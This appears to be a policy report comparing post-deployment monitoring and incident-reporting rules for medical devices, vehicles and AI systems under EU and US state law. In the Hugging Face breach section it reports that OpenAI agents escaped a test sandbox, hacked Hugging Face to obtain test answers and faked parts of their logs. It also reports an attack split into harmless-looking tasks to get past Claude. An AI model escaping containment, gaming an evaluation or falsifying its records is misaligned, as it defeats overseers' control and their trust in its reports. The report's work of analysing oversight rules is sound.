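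Continuous measurement would catch more of these faults, but regulators leave its design mostly to manufacturers. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) note in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* that the British and US regulators require monitoring but don't specify which data to collect, how often or how to analyse them. They studied how DERM, an AI tool that looks for skin cancer, performed at two English hospitals. Some of the researchers worked for DERM's manufacturer. The hospitals used DERM within a fixed referral process, so the researchers knew how many patients it had assessed. They also analysed its two software versions separately.

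DERM's target was to recognise at least 95% of melanomas, the deadliest common skin cancer. At the larger hospital, the first version recognised 133 of 140 (95.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 90.0% to 97.6%). If any result below 95% triggered an investigation, one more missed melanoma would have been enough. If the whole interval had to lie below 95%, it would have taken 13 missed melanomas rather than the seven that occurred. The first trigger will produce many false alarms, but under the second, nobody has to act until almost twice as many melanomas have been missed. A rule that requires only monitoring lets the manufacturer choose the trigger.

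In September 2025, the FDA opened a public consultation on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. The agency asked about performance measures, data sources, how clinicians interact with the software, and which triggers should lead to closer evaluation. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The consultation did not impose any duties on manufacturers.

### From crash reports to a vehicle recall

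Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The requirement covers self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a human driver's supervision. Companies don't have to report how many miles the systems drive, so the reports alone can't provide a crash rate.

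NHTSA's defect investigators also read complaints from owners, company data and news reports. If they see a possible pattern, they follow a fixed sequence:

1. **Preliminary evaluation:** they ask the manufacturer for information and judge whether the problem deserves more work.
2. **Engineering analysis:** they examine the suspected defect in more detail, often with tests and further data.
3. **Recall or closure:** the manufacturer recalls the vehicles, or the investigators close the case. If they find a defect and the manufacturer refuses to act, NHTSA can hold a public meeting and order a recall.

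A manufacturer can recall its vehicles at any stage. Once it decides that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. The repair for a software defect is often an update sent over the internet.

The legal question is whether the vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal use can establish a defect, even if only a small share of the vehicles fail. Investigators therefore do not have to calculate a rate of harm or show that one model crashes more often than others.

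Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, went through the whole sequence. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021 after identifying 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022. In December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to add warnings and controls meant to keep drivers attentive, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis.

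NHTSA closed the engineering analysis in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot by drivers appeared to have played a part. The same day, the agency opened a new investigation into whether the recall update was adequate, partly because updated cars had also crashed.

NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate even after almost three years, because Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed. NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. A recall still followed, because investigators could examine individual crashes and see that drivers had failed to react to hazards that an attentive person would have noticed.

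NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo's driverless cars in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and other unexpected behaviour, including crashes into gates and chains. A year later, Waymo filed a recall of the software in 1,212 cars, which it had already updated. NHTSA closed the case in July 2025 without an engineering analysis. The specific fault with chains and gates led to a recall even though Waymo's average crash rate was low.

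### How the rules compare

| Rules | Who decides | What is enough to act | What is known about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines, section 505(o)(3) | FDA | Information about a serious risk, if reports and surveillance cannot resolve it | Sales, prescriptions and health records |
| US devices, section 522 | FDA | A device that meets one of three conditions | Mostly the manufacturer's sales data |
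| EU medicines, imposed studies | European Medicines Agency, then the European Commission | Concern about a risk | Sales, prescriptions and health records |
| EU devices, Article 88 | Manufacturer, then national authorities | A significant increase that may create an unacceptable risk | Whatever the manufacturer's plan collects |
| US vehicles, defect investigations | NHTSA | A possible pattern to investigate; a safety defect for a recall | Number of vehicles, but often not miles with automation switched on |

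Only Article 88 depends on a statistical result, and the manufacturer chooses the statistical method. The other rules let officials weigh timing, severity and plausibility alongside the number of reports. This discretion allowed the CDC to act on RotaShield when there were fewer reports than expected, which a purely numerical trigger would have prevented. But discretion also makes it easy to do nothing. When a regulator has no obligation to act at a given point, outsiders cannot tell whether it examined a signal and rejected it or never looked. A numerical trigger could require officials to examine a signal and publish their reasons, while leaving them free to act earlier.

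Public data on whether follow-up happens on time are much better for medicines than for medical devices or vehicles. The FDA publishes the status of required drug studies every year, so outsiders can see that many run late. For vehicles, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2023 that NHTSA's investigations often missed the agency's own time targets.

Delays matter more for software than for drugs, because software can change during a study. The two hospitals used the first version of DERM for only about nine months before the second replaced it. Section 522 would allow a manufacturer to start surveillance after such a version had been replaced. For AI-enabled devices, an order would have to specify which versions the study covers, require the manufacturer to keep the old ones for testing, and set a first deadline measured in weeks.

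These powers also depend on the kind of product, and none of them normally covers a general-purpose chatbot. The FDA could order a study of insulin-dosing software used by a few thousand patients, but it has no comparable power over such a chatbot, even if millions of people ask it about their insulin.

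## Rules that trigger reports and investigations for AI systems

Newer AI laws in the EU and several US states cover general-purpose chatbots. These laws require developers to report serious incidents, but the trigger is nearly always a single grave event. Developers rarely have to report a build-up of smaller harms or a jump in how often they happen.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act counts an event as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an annotated copy of the law, lists them:

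- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency calls. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, a suspected link is enough. The deadline is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The first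 report can be incomplete.

The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes, the provider must warn the authorities first. This protects evidence that a rollback can destroy. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The article doesn't specify how to investigate, how many other cases to look for or how to estimate the rate of harm.

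For AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches. If a system like TruDi misled a surgeon in Europe and the patient had a stroke, the manufacturer would report it under the medical device rules.

Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, under a written monitoring plan. It sets no threshold at which the results must lead to a report or a study.

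The reporting duty is formally in force, but it is doubtful whether it binds anyone yet. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX of the Act, which is not among the exceptions to the general start date of 2 August 2026 listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those exceptions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of that summer's amendments, gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Many older systems may stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2027, because systems already on the market are covered only if the provider substantially modifies them.

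The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and does not appear to have published a final version.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on general-purpose models, which have separate rules. Article 55 covers the most advanced of these, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their providers must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the deadline for reporting as "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for the first year.

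The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that choose to sign it. They must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The report must include an analysis of the root cause, and the company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

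The Code also uses near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that a signatory must fully reassess its safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Near misses can also require an update to the report on a model's risks. Of all these rules, this comes closest to a trigger based on a pattern of lesser events, but it starts an internal review, and the company decides when the pattern is bad enough.

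Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to investigate and order corrective measures. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can request a model's withdrawal in serious cases and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models itself. These powers could serve the same purpose as an order for a follow-up study, but the Act does not specify which signals should lead the office to use them.

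### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

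Four kinds of event qualify. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of them require actual harm:

1. someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a person is injured or dies
2. a developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or dies
3. a catastrophe occurs, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage
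4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred, starting on 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena describe the reports these laws require as little more than a date and a brief summary. None of the three laws requires an investigation.

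SB 53 has one trigger based on a schedule instead of an event. Large developers must periodically send summaries to the state of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to make fewer or weaker assessments if such a duty applies only when they make one and there are no rules for what it must contain.

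| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
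| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. They had escaped from a closed test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability and searched for the answers to the test.

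Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Nobody had died or been injured, so only the fourth category could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read that exclusion more narrowly, since the test was designed to measure hacking and not to provoke an attack on a real company. In July they were also unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. This became less uncertain in late August, more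 than two weeks after the state had given its view, when the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

The last condition, a materially increased risk of catastrophe, was the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether the risk has materially increased, or whether a model was being deceptive, until someone has investigated. The law thus makes reporting depend on facts that the report was supposed to help establish.

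European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public. An official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally" (Foo, Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials did not say that the law had required OpenAI to tell them. Stealing test answers is not obviously one of the four harms in the Act, but the Code, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets its own deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable under EU rules but that future ones may not be.

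OpenAI later filed a formal serious incident report about another episode, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki. The Commission confirmed the filing in September and said it was examining the report, but did not say when OpenAI had filed it or under which article. Hennis argues that this episode did not clearly meet the Act's definition either. A company may report more than it has to, particularly when regulators and the press are watching, so these notifications don't show how it would treat an ambiguous incident that nobody else had noticed.

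The breach had other consequences in the US, none of them required by SB 53. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

### Single events, patterns and rates

A law can base its trigger on one grave event, on a pattern of lesser events or on a change in rate.

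| Rule | One grave event | Pattern of lesser events | Change in rate | Required follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | No | Left to the provider's plan | Left to the provider's plan | Continuous monitoring |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Yes | Only a "widespread infringement" | No | Investigation by the provider |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | No | No | Report on possible corrective measures |
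| Code of Practice | Yes | Internal reassessment only | No | Root-cause analysis and updates |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | None |

A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. It must be reported within two days, but someone first has to recognise that separate complaints concern the same unlawful practice.

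Unlike Article 88 of the EU's device regulation, none of these rules makes a rise in the rate of harm reportable in itself. They also do not prescribe a statistical method or require developers to carry out a study of how often the harm occurs. The investigations that Article 73 and the Code require are about the cause of an incident that has already happened.

In the earlier example, Chatbot A's 30 self-harm reports made up three times the usual share, and validation left six well-supported cases. If Chatbot A runs on one of the most advanced models, its developer might have to report each of the six to the AI Office as a death or serious harm to health. The developer would probably not have to report any of them to California, because a harmful conversation is neither a stolen model nor a catastrophe, and would be hard to classify as a loss of control. Neither the AI Office nor California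 would require a report of the tripled share.

Waiting for grave events also delays detection. Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls makes 20 dangerous errors a month, human dispatchers catch 99% of them, and each of the rest seriously harms a caller. An update then triples the errors to 60 a month. Caught errors rise from about 20 to about 59 in the first month, far more than chance could explain. Serious harm rises from one case every five months to one about every seven weeks. Over six months, the provider would expect 3.6 cases instead of 1.2. It would need four to rule out chance at the 5% level, and the probability of seeing that many is only about 50%. Article 73 would require the provider to report each case of serious harm, but not the caught errors, which would have revealed the problem months earlier.

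### Harm from several systems at once

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that a single system causes an incident in a single event. It cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between sellers. Each provider could truthfully say that its own software had worked as intended. Another example is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split the work into tasks that each looked harmless to Claude.

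The Act itself is more flexible than the draft. Its definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly, and Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But neither provision settles who should report when five companies' systems each contributed a little. The Hugging Face breach is a poor test of this problem because all of the hundreds of agents involved belonged to OpenAI.

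Fernández Ashman and her colleagues also found no route in the draft for reports by users, researchers or whistleblowers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes several channels that the Commission opened in August 2026. Anyone who gives their name can complain about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, but not about the duties of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 to 55. This excludes complaints that a developer failed to report a serious incident under Article 55. The whistleblower channel accepts anonymous reports, but it is for people with a professional connection to a provider. California's system lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, subject to the same high threshold.

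### Proposals for broader duties

In the GovAI policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Kara (2026) argues that the current rules don't reliably ensure that anyone reports such incidents, investigates them independently or learns from them. Kara proposes making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents. Making near misses reportable would be the most valuable change for signal detection, because they are more common than disasters and an increase shows up sooner.

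Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research shows why it matters who sets the terms. OpenAI gave them access voluntarily and limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how effective the relevant safeguards were or how well the company responded. An inquiry with these limits can explain much of what the agents did but can't establish when the behaviour began or whether it had become more frequent.

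Two of the other recommendations are for laws to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent. Missing logs left the version unknown in eight of Chatbot A's 23 reports. Developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, someone would check that they had fixed them, and other companies would learn the lessons. The EU rules do not routinely require that lessons reach other companies.

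None of the seven recommendations asks for usage figures. Near-miss counts would therefore share the main weakness of public incident databases.

### The case for narrow duties

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wants reporting duties to stay narrow. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the Hugging Face breach, it argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that important ones get lost, and that vague definitions lead each company to report different things. It would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. Its members have had an agreement to share certain safety information since March 2025. The Forum says this agreement has led to concrete improvements but doesn't describe any.

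The worry about the volume of reports is reasonable. If a thousand systems each had 20 near misses a month, reporting each one individually would produce 240,000 reports a year, most of them describing ordinary operation. The Forum also points out that receiving reports doesn't give a regulator the staff to act on them. The EU unit with the new enforcement powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web. But a regulator could notice an increase in near misses from monthly totals for each product version, together with the number of uses. If each system had one version in use, 12,000 short forms a year would replace the 240,000 reports. Arnold and Llerena similarly propose periodic reporting and would let companies aggregate and anonymise their reports.

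Tight deadlines can also produce unreliable reports if companies have to give the cause before they know it. The EU partly avoids this by accepting an incomplete first report. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require only a simple notice while staff are still containing the incident, and the details later.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A company that reports an ambiguous incident may be giving evidence to regulators and to people who want to sue it. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in voluntary exchanges can trigger a formal duty to report. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this may help a company's reputation more than its position in court. Kara proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. If the protection were too broad, a developer could report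 a fault it had neglected for months and escape the consequences.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so people outside the government can't use that law to get them. The Office of Emergency Services can share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first consider trade secrets, public safety and security. From 2027, it must also publish an annual summary without company names. If an event as serious as the Hugging Face breach falls below the reporting threshold, the summary may contain very little, and readers won't be able to tell whether few incidents happened or few were reportable.
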